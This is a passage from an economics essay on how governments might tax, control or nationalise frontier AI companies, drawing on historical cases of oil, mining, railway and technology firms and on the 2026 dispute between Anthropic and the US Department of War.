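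In the first stage of the transition, people still consume most of what the economy produces, so Korinek and Lockwood would tax consumption. A permanent 25% consumption tax has the same effect as a 20% tax on wages plus a one-off 20% tax on existing wealth. Unlike a tax on the normal return to capital, it does not discourage saving.

Korinek and Lockwood leave aside an open levy on existing capital, partly because people could object to it as a form of expropriation. A consumption tax lets owners keep their shares and taxes the same wealth when they spend it. An unexpected increase in that tax is still an implicit levy on what they own. The difference between taxing and seizing is therefore partly a matter of legal form here, as it was for the finished oil field.

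A tax on spending, however, doesn't reach owners who never spend their wealth. In the second stage, AI systems, or a few people who already have all they want, reinvest nearly everything, and the state has to tax capital directly. In the simplest version of the model, the best rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, roughly 4% a year. The tax applies to the AI capital itself as well as its earnings, so it is closer to an annual wealth tax than to a 4% income tax. The best rate rises to about 11% if AI capital yields a net 20% a year and people are just as patient but less willing to shift consumption between years.

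Korinek and Lockwood would tax rents heavily in both stages, wherever officials can identify them. All this describes what a well-meaning government should do, which is only weak evidence of how governments will act. The main model also holds tax rates constant over time, so it assumes that the government keeps its promise, and the whole case depends on that.

*When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (Nayebi, 2026) gives a reason why a government might stop well short of nationalisation. If the state captures about 15% of AI-related capital income, AI must become five to seven times as productive as earlier automation before the state could pay for transfers worth 11% of GDP. Capturing 33% lowers that threshold to 3.2 times. Full nationalisation lowers it further, but by a smaller amount and through a much larger intervention. The model keeps the saving rate fixed, so it ignores any investment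 that higher taxes would discourage.

### The proposed AI taxes

American proposals became so numerous in 2026 that two surveys of them appeared in October alone: Brookings' *Taxing artificial intelligence* (2026) and Ramzanali's list of 34 options for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy centre. The table uses Ramzanali's six groups and adds what the options in each group mainly fall on.

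| What is taxed | Options | Main burden |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres (10) | Sales and use, property, electricity, emissions, water, facility fees, gross receipts, loss of federal tax preferences, cloud computing, contributions to the federal telecoms access fund | Investment and running costs |
| Chips (2) | Computer equipment; tariffs or export fees on AI chips | Investment |
| Data (3) | Data in general, surveillance data, data brokers | Inputs |
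| AI companies and products (10) | AI revenue, tokens, digital services, surveillance advertising, digital goods, robot receipts, robotaxis, windfall profits, public ownership, AI personhood | Mostly sales and use; rent for the windfall tax |
| Automation (4) | Robots, equal taxation of labour and capital, layoffs, a surcharge for displaced workers | Employers' choice of machines over staff |
| General taxes (5) | Value-added tax, corporate income, capital gains, wealth and inheritance, ending a tax break on small-company shares | Consumption, or capital generally |

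Only the windfall profits tax directly targets rent. Several of the others serve different purposes, such as charging data centres for the water they use, and their supporters would not mind if water use fell as a result. Democrats have made most of the proposals in Congress, while Republicans have been largely quiet, as Leddy reports in *Republicans hesitant on AI taxes, says expert*. Wyden (2026), for instance, proposes an excise tax on data centres and an end to their investment incentives.

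Taxes on use and investment have drawbacks as a way to raise money. Gordon and Patel point out in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that taxing the computing power used to train models discourages training. A token tax, which charges for the fragments of text that a model processes, falls on productive and wasteful uses alike. Michel adds in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* that taxes on AI's inputs pile up as one business sells to another.

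Suppose a hospital pays 10 for an AI service that is worth 10.20 to it and costs 9.50 to supply. A token tax of 1 would prevent the sale, although the supplier was earning at most 0.50 in rent. A supplier earning 50 in rent on the same number of tokens would also pay 1.

Supporters of token taxes reply that profits are the wrong thing to tax if the aim is to help displaced workers. In an interview excerpted on TaxProf Blog, a defender of one token tax says that its revenue would grow as AI caused unemployment, whereas corporate profits might have nothing to do with AI. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, add that a token tax collects money where people use AI, so a country can tax models hosted abroad. These are advantages, especially for countries without their own AI companies, but the tax would still discourage useful sales. Korinek and Lockwood would reduce that effect by exempting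 business use, as a value-added tax does. The exemption would also remove much of the revenue from companies that replace their staff with AI.

A broader tax on capital has supporters too. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that advanced AI and robotics will undermine the usual reason for sparing capital from tax, that workers need machines to be productive. The economist Brian Albrecht replies that this reason holds until robots have completely replaced workers, according to a piece excerpted on TaxProf Blog. Korinek and Lockwood's stages suggest that both arguments could be right at different times.

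The Tax Foundation doubts that AI needs its own tax, because existing taxes on corporate income, capital gains and property would probably capture unusually high returns. Gordon and Patel also prefer general taxes on capital income, but think current rates are too low. They accept that a true windfall tax would not affect investment, but warn that windfalls are hard to capture and that substantial revenue may be years away.

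A Norwegian-style tax would come closer to taxing rent, but it would cost the US government money at first. At a 78% rate, the Treasury would have borne about $10.5 billion of OpenAI's $13.5 billion operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, and much of the industry's spending on data centres. The US already lets companies write off much of their equipment early, but its tax rate is 21% and it doesn't refund their losses. If Congress took 78% of later profits without sharing the earlier losses, it would tax quasi-rent as well as rent, and investors who expected this would build less.

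## The case that technology companies keep the upper hand

Companies have some power over any tax because investors can respond by building less. In oil and mining, companies lose much of that power once a project is finished, as the obsolescing bargain predicts. A third group of observers thinks companies keep this power far longer where products keep changing, because the state needs the next product as well as the present factory. They expect such companies to avoid seizure and to keep most of their profits.

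### When the state needs the next product

In the earlier seizure example, a state that received half the rent from an oil field seized it once the year's rent passed 60. In later years the field would earn the state 6 a year, worth 54 in all. Suppose the asset is instead a computer factory, and the state can't get new designs. After the first year the factory's income halves annually as its products go out of date, so the later years bring in 3, 1.5 and so on, for a total of 6.

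Honouring the deal still brings 45 in later years. The gain from seizing is now 0.1*R* − 39, where *R* is this year's rent. This exceeds the cost of 15 only when *R* is above 540, so the boom has to be nine times as large to make seizure worthwhile.

This protects the company from seizure much better than from taxes. The company will keep supplying designs as long as doing so is profitable, so a state that raised its share from 50% to 60% might lose nothing. How much the state can take depends on whether the company has a better use for its engineers elsewhere.

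*Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* (Kobrin, 1987) examined whether bargains decay outside oil and mining, using data on 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 developing countries. Kobrin measured a parent company's bargaining success by the share of the subsidiary it owned. Relative bargaining power helped explain the outcomes, but Kobrin found no inherent tendency for power to shift to the host state. It could shift where the technology was mature and the subsidiary was not part of a worldwide production network. Where technology kept changing, the bargain decayed very slowly, and the company's power might even grow.

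One of Kobrin's footnotes suggests why. In 1982 American multinationals spent about $260 million on research and development for their subsidiaries in developing countries, compared with $37.6 billion for the parent companies at home. A government that took over a subsidiary would have acquired a factory and almost none of the research. About a third of the subsidiaries in Kobrin's sample were in Brazil or Mexico, but adjusting for this did not change the conclusions. The study compared subsidiaries with one another and did not follow each bargain over time, so its conclusions about change are partly inferred.

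### India and IBM

*Enhancing the Obsolescing Bargain Theory* (Vachani, 1995) did follow companies over time, and found that their bargaining position weakened. In 1973 India passed a law that limited most foreign companies to 40% of their Indian subsidiaries. Companies with "sophisticated" technology could keep 74%, and pure exporters could keep full ownership. According to the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, 881 companies applied to keep more than the standard share and only 150 succeeded.

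Vachani used data on American, British and other European subsidiaries, and distinguished the share a company held at one time from the proportion it retained over the years. Overall, the foreign owners' shares fell. Eden and colleagues, who date the data to 1973–85, report that companies with more advanced technology and larger investments retained more. This fits Kobrin's finding, but the law gave high-technology companies better terms, which may explain some of the association.

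IBM's experience in India suggests that technology alone is not enough for a company to keep the upper hand. The American computer company had 70% of India's office machine market by the early 1970s. When the government asked it to share ownership in 1966 and 1968, it refused and kept full ownership. A decade later the government insisted that IBM reduce its stake to 40%. IBM offered to split its business in two and keep full ownership of one half, but India declined, and IBM left in 1978.

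The threat to leave had failed because India could manage without what IBM sold. *Quest for Self-Sufficiency in Technological Development* (Negandhi and Palia, 1987) describes IBM's business in India as built largely on reconditioned second-hand machines, while European and Japanese companies offered alternatives. Indian firms filled the gap, and the output of India's computer and instruments sector rose from 1.19 billion rupees in 1978 to 4.27 billion in 1984. IBM later came back to compete for Indian contracts. To keep the upper hand, a company therefore needs to be ahead of its rivals in the technology it supplies to the country, not just in what it has elsewhere.

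### Mexico's carmakers

Mexico is the standard example of companies gaining power after they enter a country. Bennett and Sharpe (1979) interviewed executives and officials who had negotiated the founding rules of Mexico's car industry between 1960 and 1964 for *Agenda Setting and Bargaining Power*. Until then, plants in Mexico mostly assembled imported kits. The government wanted companies to make 60% of each vehicle in the country, accept majority Mexican ownership and change their models less often. Above all, it wanted only three to five manufacturers. Mexicans bought just 65,000 cars and trucks in 1962, so if there were more manufacturers, their factories would be too small to be efficient.

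No large carmaker wanted to leave Mexico to its competitors, and 18 companies applied, so the government should have been able to choose among them. But the US ambassador made clear that Washington would object if Mexico excluded American firms. Japan, which bought about 70% of Mexico's cotton exports, threatened to buy less unless Mexico admitted Nissan. Some Mexican officials thought this was a bluff, since Japan's mills could not easily replace the cotton, but the ministries disagreed and the president told officials to be less strict.

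Mexico approved ten firms and dropped its rules on ownership and models. It did get 60% local content, which the carmakers had not seriously resisted, and it reserved most parts-making for a separate supplier industry.

Bennett and Sharpe think the state was strongest at this point. Once the factories opened, the companies had Mexican suppliers, dealers, workers and customers who would suffer if they left. Nationalisation was not a credible threat while the designs came from abroad. Foreign ownership also grew. Volkswagen bought its Mexican licensee outright in 1963, and Chrysler raised its stake in its local partner from 33% to 99% by 1971.

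Still, they argue in their conclusion that power shifted but do not measure the shift, and later governments did win something. In *Transnational Corporations, Export-Promotion Policies, and U.S.-Mexican Automotive Trade*, Bennett and Sharpe describe a 1977 decree that significantly increased the exports Mexico required from every carmaker. The government could still require more of the industry even though it could not rebuild it.

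### From one deal to many

Neither India nor Mexico fits neatly into a theory about a single entry deal that decays. Eden and colleagues therefore replace it with a *political bargaining model*, in which companies and governments negotiate repeatedly over many policies that affect an industry. Several companies may take part, as allies or rivals. The party that gets closest to its goals wins, so a company can keep all its shares and still lose, for example on taxes.

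The revised model keeps the main elements of Vernon's, namely each side's goals, resources and constraints. Power comes from the ability to withhold something the other side wants and can't easily find elsewhere. Trade agreements, investment treaties and home governments all limit what a state can do with its power. Eden and colleagues treat the obsolescing bargain as a "useful but rare" case within this larger pattern.

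The model is so flexible that it can explain nearly any result after the fact, and Eden and colleagues do not test it. It does help explain cases the older theory handles badly, where a company wins even though its assets can't move, because it has political allies.

### Canada's energy programme

In October 1980 Canada's federal government announced the National Energy Program, which aimed to put half of the oil and gas industry under Canadian ownership by 1990. According to Multinational Monitor (1980), the program placed an 8% tax on the industry's operating revenue, and companies could not deduct this tax from their other federal tax. A new tax on natural gas would rise from 30 to 75 cents per thousand cubic feet by 1983. Grants that favoured Canadian firms replaced an existing tax allowance.

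The government also claimed a 25% share of exploration and production interests on federal land, including those that companies already held. Olmstead, Krauland and Orentlicher, in *Expropriation in the Energy Industry*, argued that this was expropriation under international law and required compensation.

*Canada's new national energy program on oil and gas* records that companies cut their budgets, suspended projects and moved drilling rigs to the United States. They also enlisted the US government, which accused Canada of breaking several international agreements. Eden and colleagues, summarising a 1986 study by Barbara Jenkins, credit these moves with defeating the programme.

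The companies had a great deal of help from Alberta, falling oil prices and a new government. Alberta, the main oil-producing province, saw the programme as a federal attempt to take its revenue and planned to cut its oil output by 15% in three stages, according to the Heritage Community Foundation, a Canadian history organisation. A 1981 deal ended the cuts and gave both governments an agreed share of the revenue, but it also raised the federal revenue tax to an effective 12%. Oil prices then fell, and Canada dismantled the programme in phases from 1982 because of changed world conditions, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *National Energy Program*. In 1985 a new Conservative government agreed with the producing provinces to free oil prices and phase out the revenue tax.

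So the companies didn't defeat the tax quickly, and they might not have defeated it at all if oil had stayed expensive. Their ability to drill elsewhere still probably mattered. *Taxation of oil and gas revenues* finds that the disputed taxes were comparable with Britain's, but American taxes were more attractive and the US was deregulating its industry.

### Australia's mining tax

Australia's defeat was faster and more complete. In May 2010, during a boom in iron ore and coal, Kevin Rudd's Labor government proposed a 40% *resource super profits tax*, to start in July 2012. Mining companies would pay it on profits above a return equal to the long-term government bond rate. The government would refund the royalties they paid to the states and bear 40% of their losses.

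This was similar to Norway's method, but at a lower rate, so in principle the tax alone gave companies no reason to cancel a worthwhile project. The main difference was that Australia would spread its contribution to a mine's costs over time, with interest, instead of paying it upfront.

The companies objected that the bond rate was far below the return mining investors required, and that the tax would apply to mines they had already built. They also doubted a future government would pay the refunds. A tax on rent costs the owners of the richest existing mines the most, however little it discourages new ones, so those owners had good reason to fight it even if the economics was sound.

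The industry spent about A$22 million on its campaign, mostly on advertisements warning that the tax would reduce jobs and investment. Xstrata, a Swiss-based mining company, suspended A$586 million of spending in Queensland. Rudd's popularity was already falling, partly because he had postponed a promised carbon-trading scheme, and on 24 June his party replaced him with Julia Gillard. Eight days later she announced a new tax, which her government had negotiated with the three largest mining companies, BHP Billiton, Rio Tinto and Xstrata.

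The minerals resource rent tax covered only coal and iron ore. Its rate was 30%, but an automatic 25% allowance reduced the effective rate to 22.5%, and companies paid nothing until their returns exceeded the bond rate plus seven percentage points. They could also deduct the market value of their existing mines as of May 2010, instead of what the mines had cost.

The last concession was especially valuable. A mine's market value is roughly what investors expect to earn from it, including the rent. If a mine cost 100 but was worth 400 in the boom, its owner could deduct the 400 over the mine's life. The deduction sheltered much of the rent that investors already expected in 2010, so the tax applied mainly to unexpected gains after that date.

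The government had forecast that the tax would raise A$10.5 billion in its first two years. It raised A$126 million in its first six months and about A$200 million in its first full year. Part of the shortfall came from lower ore prices and from increases in state royalties, which companies could credit against the tax. Parliament repealed the tax in 2014 under a conservative government that had campaigned against it.

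### The argument applied to AI

People who expect AI companies to win in the same way usually begin with competition from China. In Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026), Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican who co-chairs the Senate's AI caucus, warns that if the US taxes AI, "you slow it down, and it goes elsewhere". He would rather have the leading decisions made in America than in China. A tax limited to true rent should not slow AI development, but most of the taxes under discussion are not limited to rent, and a legislator worried about China may not want to risk a tax that does slow it.

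The argument from skills is closer to Kobrin's. A few companies know how to build frontier models, and a model loses much of its value when a better one appears. A government that took over a company and lost its researchers would be like the state with the computer factory. India's experience with IBM suggests a limit to this argument, because a government needs any particular company much less if several others offer something nearly as good.

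AI companies and their investors also have money for politics. Leading the Future, a political fund, started in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, several times what the Australian miners spent. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The fund mainly works to prevent state-level AI regulation, so it is only indirect evidence of how the industry would fight a tax.

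Not all technology companies want to fight a new tax. Roll Call quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that extreme inequality would justify "a more robust tax policy", and that billionaires who do not support a good version will get a bad one.

Household savings may protect the companies from taxes more than lobbying does. Many Americans hold shares through their pensions, and share prices respond to a tax long before it raises any money. If investors came to expect 20% less after-tax profit from Anthropic, and nothing else changed, its value of around $2.2 trillion would fall by about $440 billion. Bostrom's suggestion that AI companies sell shares widely relies on this effect. But the richest tenth of American households own nearly nine-tenths of household-owned shares, which makes the protection weaker than it looks. Most voters would gain from a tax on AI profits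 if the government shared the proceeds equally.

Some opponents of state ownership object on principle, regardless of whether governments or companies hold more power. In a 2026 article, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, rejects every form of state ownership, from outright nationalisation to minority shares and profit-sharing "partnerships". It argues that officials would choose which firms and technical approaches survive, that companies would compete for political favour, and that innovation would slow, which would help America's rivals. It prefers broad-based taxes and general regulation.

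R Street's evidence on favouritism comes partly from Alfred Kahn, the economist who helped abolish the US airline regulator after running it. Kahn thought regulators responsible for an industry gradually come to equate the public interest with the interests of its existing companies. A government that owned half of the leading AI companies would have another reason to favour them, since a successful new rival would reduce the value of its shares.

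R Street worries most about speech, because an official with a stake in an AI company could press it to change its models' answers. R Street notes that the Trump administration has acquired stakes or "golden shares" in a dozen companies, and has used its powers over U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable plant in Illinois open. The objection is serious for shares that carry control, but much weaker for non-voting shares in an independent fund, which would give officials income but no say over a model's answers.

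Canada and Australia may be poor guides to what the US government could do, because both faced companies that could invest elsewhere. Canada's oil companies could invest in Texas instead, and Australia's large miners had projects on several continents. To have the same leverage, an American AI company would need an equally good alternative to the United States, and it is uncertain whether its staff and data centres could move.

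The companies in Canada and Mexico could also ask the US government for help. An American company can't do that when the US government is the one demanding money, but it still can when a foreign government is. In June 2025, Canada abandoned a 3% tax on large technology companies' digital revenue the day before the first payments were due, because President Trump had broken off trade talks over it.

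Australia is the closer comparison for the United States. BHP had its headquarters in Melbourne, the miners could not move the ore deposits abroad, and they won mainly by frightening voters and a nervous governing party. Mining employed less than 2% of Australian workers, so an AI company with a small workforce could conceivably win the same way. It would have a harder time if voters already blamed it for taking their jobs.

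## The case that governments will want control more than money

A fourth group of observers thinks governments intervene in strategic industries mainly because the state depends on them, and that profits are secondary. A treasury can manage without any particular tax, such as the one Australia's miners defeated, but a navy can't operate without fuel. If these observers are right, a government might leave an AI company's profits alone but insist on a say over what its models do and who can use them.

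### Oil for the Royal Navy

Shortly before the First World War, Britain began building warships that burned oil instead of coal. Oil gave them more speed and range, but Britain had plenty of coal and almost no oil. The Anglo-Persian Oil Company, which later became BP, had a large field in Persia (now Iran) and was running short of capital.

In June 1914 Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the navy, asked the House of Commons to let the government buy 51% of the Anglo-Persian Oil Company for £2.2 million. The House agreed by 254 votes to 18. The money went into the company as new capital, so no existing owner had to sell. The government could appoint two directors with a veto over naval fuel contracts and major political questions, and it promised to leave ordinary business to the rest of the board. A separate contract secured oil for the navy for twenty years on favourable terms.

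Private investors kept nearly half the company and their full share of its profits. The state received the rest because it had paid for the shares, not because it had a veto. The investment did very well, and Britain kept a large holding until 1987. Money was also part of the motive from the start, since Churchill complained to the Commons about the prices Shell charged the navy.

### Railways and telephones in wartime

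By December 1917, eight months after the United States entered the First World War, loaded freight cars were jamming the eastern ports, and the competing railway companies could not clear them. President Woodrow Wilson took control of the railways on December 28. The companies kept their property, and the government in effect rented it. Under a law of March 1918, each company received a yearly payment equal to its average operating income over the three years to June 1917. The payments totaled roughly $900 million a year.

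Costs then rose faster than fares and freight rates. The government lost more than $1 billion before it returned the railways on March 1, 1920, while the owners still received their guaranteed income.

The Post Office ran the telephone system from August 1918 to the end of July 1919 on similar terms. Its contract with AT&T, the dominant company, covered AT&T's interest payments and its usual 8% dividend. Officials cited wartime security, but Albert Burleson, the postmaster general, had wanted a public telephone system well before the war.

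In both industries the state had complete operating control, and shareholders held something close to a government bond. They gave up any profits from a wartime boom but avoided the losses. Congress claimed a share of high profits only in the 1920 law that returned the railways. Under that law, a railway that earned more than 6% on the value of its property had to pay half of the excess into a federal fund, which could lend to other railways. Congress repealed this rule in 1933.

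### The monopoly on fissile material

The Atomic Energy Act, which President Harry Truman signed on August 1, 1946, went much further. Congress mainly wanted to keep the bomb secret. The Act gave a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of all fissile material in the United States (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction), with compensation for any private owner. It also put most of the plants that made the material under public ownership and barred patents on inventions useful only for producing it or for weapons.

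There was hardly any private profit to take, because the government had paid for the whole nuclear industry during the war. DuPont had built and run the plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington State, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. After 1946 companies could still mine uranium and operate the Atomic Energy Commission's plants under contract, but they had no claim on the value of what the plants made. Congress let companies own reactors in 1954 and nuclear material in 1964, once civilian nuclear power looked promising.

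People who expect a "Manhattan Project" for AI have this history in mind. But the financing is very different. Private investors have paid for frontier AI and would expect compensation for companies worth trillions of dollars.

### Why control might stop short of ownership

Most proponents of the idea of soft nationalisation expect officials to add one power after another rather than take control in a single takeover. These powers could include reporting rules, tests before release, limits on customers and uses, licences for large training runs, priority access to chips, and perhaps seats on company boards.

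The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* lays out the steps the US government is likely to take. The government would first demand information about models and computing clusters, then require companies to get permission for some training runs and releases. Later it would bring the companies into classified work and direct some of their capacity. It would seriously consider ownership only if all these steps failed, or after a crisis.

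The earlier seizure example shows why a state might take some control of an oil field without seizing it. In a normal year, seizing the field would gain the state 10 and cost it 15. Suppose a secure fuel supply is worth another 20 to the state, so that seizure has a net value of 15. If a supply contract with a veto provides 18 of that 20 and costs 1 to enforce, its net value is 17, and the state leaves the field in private hands.

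If a contract always provides nine-tenths of the security that ownership would, seizure becomes the better choice once security is worth more than 40, because the missing tenth is then worth more than the cost of seizing.

The Cairo Review lists four developments that could push Washington towards the later steps or beyond them:

- a model crosses a recognised threshold in areas such as cyberattack, biology or autonomous research
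- officials learn of a major advance too late, or can't evaluate it themselves
- the armed forces come to depend on frontier models
- a rival such as China makes a breakthrough, or combines frontier models with its military in a threatening way

Dependence and rivalry raise the value of control, while a loss of visibility makes the milder powers less effective.

An early version of the capability trigger has already occurred. Anthropic judged its Mythos model too dangerous for general release because it was so good at finding software vulnerabilities, and gave it only to selected organisations. The US government's response was fairly mild. An executive order in June 2026 rejected licensing and set up a voluntary 30-day process for government access to models before release. The government also temporarily restricted access to Fable 5, a public version of Mythos, because of a reported way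 around its safeguards. According to the Cairo Review, nobody had settled who had the authority to make that decision.

Governments have practical as well as legal reasons not to take over AI companies. The Cairo Review predicts that even China, which has far more power over its companies than the United States has over its own, will steer them without taking them over, because a state-owned laboratory could lose its best researchers and fall behind.

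### Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026 the US government fought openly with Anthropic, a frontier AI company, over control. American intelligence and defence agencies had used the company's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department told Anthropic that autumn to drop its usage restrictions and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

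On February 24, 2026, the department's secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a category Congress had created for the risk of an adversary sabotaging military systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing private industry towards national defence, to make the company supply Claude without the restrictions.

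Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, called the threats contradictory because one treated Claude as dangerous and the other treated it as essential. He argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that the law had not caught up with AI surveillance. He accepted that the department could choose another supplier. The government held that no supplier should have a veto over the military. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, later wrote that operational control belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company" (CGTN, 2026).

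On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth went further and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The formal letter that followed was narrower. Amodei (2026) said in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the letter covered only the use of Claude in the department's own contracts, and offered to keep supplying models at nominal cost during the transition.

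The department had designated Anthropic under two separate statutes, as the company's appeal brief explained (Anthropic 2026), so the company sued in two courts and got opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most claims on August 27. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it in public, and that Hegseth had no power to ban contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. The evidence included an email in which a senior official told Amodei, the day after the department finalised the designation, that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

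The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., was much more deferential on the other designation, which it refused to suspend in April. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the judges weighed financial harm to one company against the prospect of courts managing how the military obtains AI during a war.

On September 25 the same court ruled two to one for the department. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national security tasks. The ruling lets the department keep removing Claude from its systems and bar Claude from defence work (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

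Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the decision would expose American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to the rehearing. Since 2018, the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases.

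The government never asked for a share of Anthropic's profits, which fits the view that control matters more to it than money. But it expelled the company instead of taking it over, and it could do so because, as Hegseth told Anthropic, the department had "many other vendors". India was in a similar position when it let IBM leave. If Lin was right about the motive, the episode is also better evidence of how this administration treats critics than of military need. Still, officials did not want to go without the best models. In April, with Lin's suspension in force, the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using Mythos.

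### Who keeps the profits

The dispute could have cost Anthropic a lot without bringing the government any money. The company estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", mostly by driving away other customers. Restrictions on releases can have the same effect, because neither the company nor the government earns money from a model the company can't sell.

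Control through government contracts would probably leave most profits private. Under one common type of contract, the US government reimburses a company's costs and adds a fixed fee, which the law caps at 10% of the estimated cost, or 15% for research. The cap does not apply to the company's earnings from other customers. Anthropic's $200 million government agreement, if spread evenly, would have brought in at most $25 million a quarter, about 0.15% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

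A desire for control can still put profits at greater risk. In the oil example, seizing the field costs the state 15 and gains it a tenth of this year's rent plus 9 from later years, so a state with no security concerns seizes once the rent passes 60. Suppose security is worth 20, and a contract could provide 17 of it after costs. Seizure then provides 3 more in security than the contract would, so the field itself has to bring in only 12 instead of 15, which it does once the rent passes 30. If the contract provided all 20 at no cost, the threshold would still be 60. Officials who care mainly about control may therefore end up taking the profits, especially if milder powers work badly.

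A takeover might destroy the profits. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a blogger who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier AI company, imagines the government first forcing Anthropic to hand over an existing model. Within months that model is out of date, so officials demand the latest one, and then a version without its built-in refusals. A few senior researchers resign, and the rest work more slowly. Investors grow nervous, and the company can no longer raise enough money to pay for the computing power it has ordered. The government guarantees the company's debts in return for board seats and closer oversight, which slow the company further, so the government ends up controlling a company that has lost its lead.

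The story is invented, and it assumes employees react badly at each step. Many might stay, particularly in a war they supported. But it illustrates a problem that the railway takeover largely avoided, because most railway workers had no rival employer outside government control and the tracks did not go out of date in a year.

### Rescue after failure

A frontier company could also run out of money without government pressure. In an August 2026 proposal on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that the United States should nationalise OpenAI and Anthropic if financial markets reject them. They think this could happen because models cost a lot to train and lose their value within months, while competitors give away models that are only slightly worse.

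Under their plan, public laboratories would develop the models, and local or regional bodies would run the data centres much like water or electricity utilities. The public would gain more open models that did not serve advertisers. Executives and investors would not receive generous payouts, and researchers' pay would move towards civil service levels.

The plan would work best if the whole industry collapsed. If OpenAI and Anthropic failed but their competitors survived, Google and others could hire their researchers by offering far more than the government paid them. Anthropic is a long way from failure at its current share price, though OpenAI's $13.5 billion quarterly operating loss makes failure easier to imagine. A government that took over Anthropic would also have to deal with the company's roughly $895 billion of spending commitments, perhaps by having a bankruptcy court reduce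 them first.

Schneier and Sanders assume there would be few profits to collect, but a rescued company can recover. In 2008 the US government took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two mortgage companies facing ruinous losses. In return for its support, it received preferred shares and the right to buy 79.9% of their ordinary shares. As the companies returned to profit in 2012, the Treasury changed the terms to take nearly all their profits. By 2019 it had collected about $300 billion, after providing $191 billion in support. A government that rescued an AI company on similar terms could collect most of the profits from a later boom without having seized a profitable business.

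## Which conditions predicted expropriation

Oil offers the best test of whether large profits lead governments to seize companies and whether political checks prevent it, because its price is public and researchers have lists of takeovers going back to 1919. If large profits lead to seizure, governments should have taken companies mainly when prices were high. If political checks prevent it, seizures should have been rare under strong courts and legislatures, whatever the price.

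### The wave of the 1970s

Most of the statistics start from lists compiled by Kobrin, one covering oil production from 1919 to 1980 and another covering foreign companies in all industries from 1960. Kobrin also studied manufacturing subsidiaries. Eight developing countries had nationalised their oil before 1970, but these takeovers were mostly small, and the production involved came to only 4.6% of the 1970 total outside the United States and the communist countries. In the 1970s nearly every important oil producer in the developing world followed (Çakır Melek 2014, *Productivity, Nationalization, and the Role of “News”*).

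The wave of expropriations went well beyond oil. Kennedy (1992), in *Relations between transnational corporations and Governments of host countries*, counts 598 acts of expropriation in 79 developing countries between 1960 and 1985. In a longer count, from 1922 to 2006, more than half of all acts occurred from 1970 to 1976. Manufacturing accounts for 24% of the acts in that longer count, oil for 18%, mining for 12%, and banking and insurance for 10%.

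A high oil price gives a government a reason to seize an oil field, but it doesn't explain why governments also seized banks and tea estates in the same years. Kennedy thinks the other cause was mainly a reaction against foreign control, especially in former colonies.

Natural resources were still the most exposed. Hajzler finds in *Resource-based FDI and Expropriation in Developing Economies* that the primary sector, mostly mining and oil in these data, accounted for about 40% of expropriation acts but about 22% of developing countries' output. Hajzler also cites work by Duncan showing that governments tend to expropriate when a mineral's price is above its trend, so the link with prices extends beyond oil.

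Seizures became rare in the 1980s. *The Demise of Expropriation as an Instrument of LDC Policy 1980-1992* (Minor, 1994; LDC means "less-developed country") extended Kobrin's count and concluded that expropriation was unlikely to return soon. But it returned in the 2000s, when oil became expensive again.

This is weaker support for the price explanation than it first appears, because the decline had begun by the late 1970s and the second large jump in the oil price, in 1979 and 1980, did not reverse it. Kennedy reports that Kobrin gave four reasons for the decline. Governments had already nationalised almost all foreign oil and mining companies by 1976, so there was little left to take. Memories of colonial rule were fading, and countries with growing debts needed foreign capital. Kobrin's most important reason was that officials had become better at controlling companies through regulation,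 so they had less need to own them.

### Prices and political checks

Guriev and colleagues tested whether oil prices and political checks each predicted nationalisation. Their first sample, described in VoxEU, contains 73 nationalisations of foreign-owned oil producers between 1960 and 2002, and the published version extends to 2006. They compared the oil price with its long-run trend and measured political checks with a seven-point index of constraints on the executive. A country scores 1 if nothing regularly limits its ruler, and 7 if bodies such as the legislature have at least as much power as the ruler in most matters.

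Nationalisation was more likely when the oil price was above trend and when constraints were weak. Using a general measure of democracy in place of constraints gave the same result. The pattern also held within countries over time. This makes it more convincing, because the many differences between Venezuela and Norway that might explain why only Venezuela seizes oil companies matter much less when Venezuela is compared with itself in different years.

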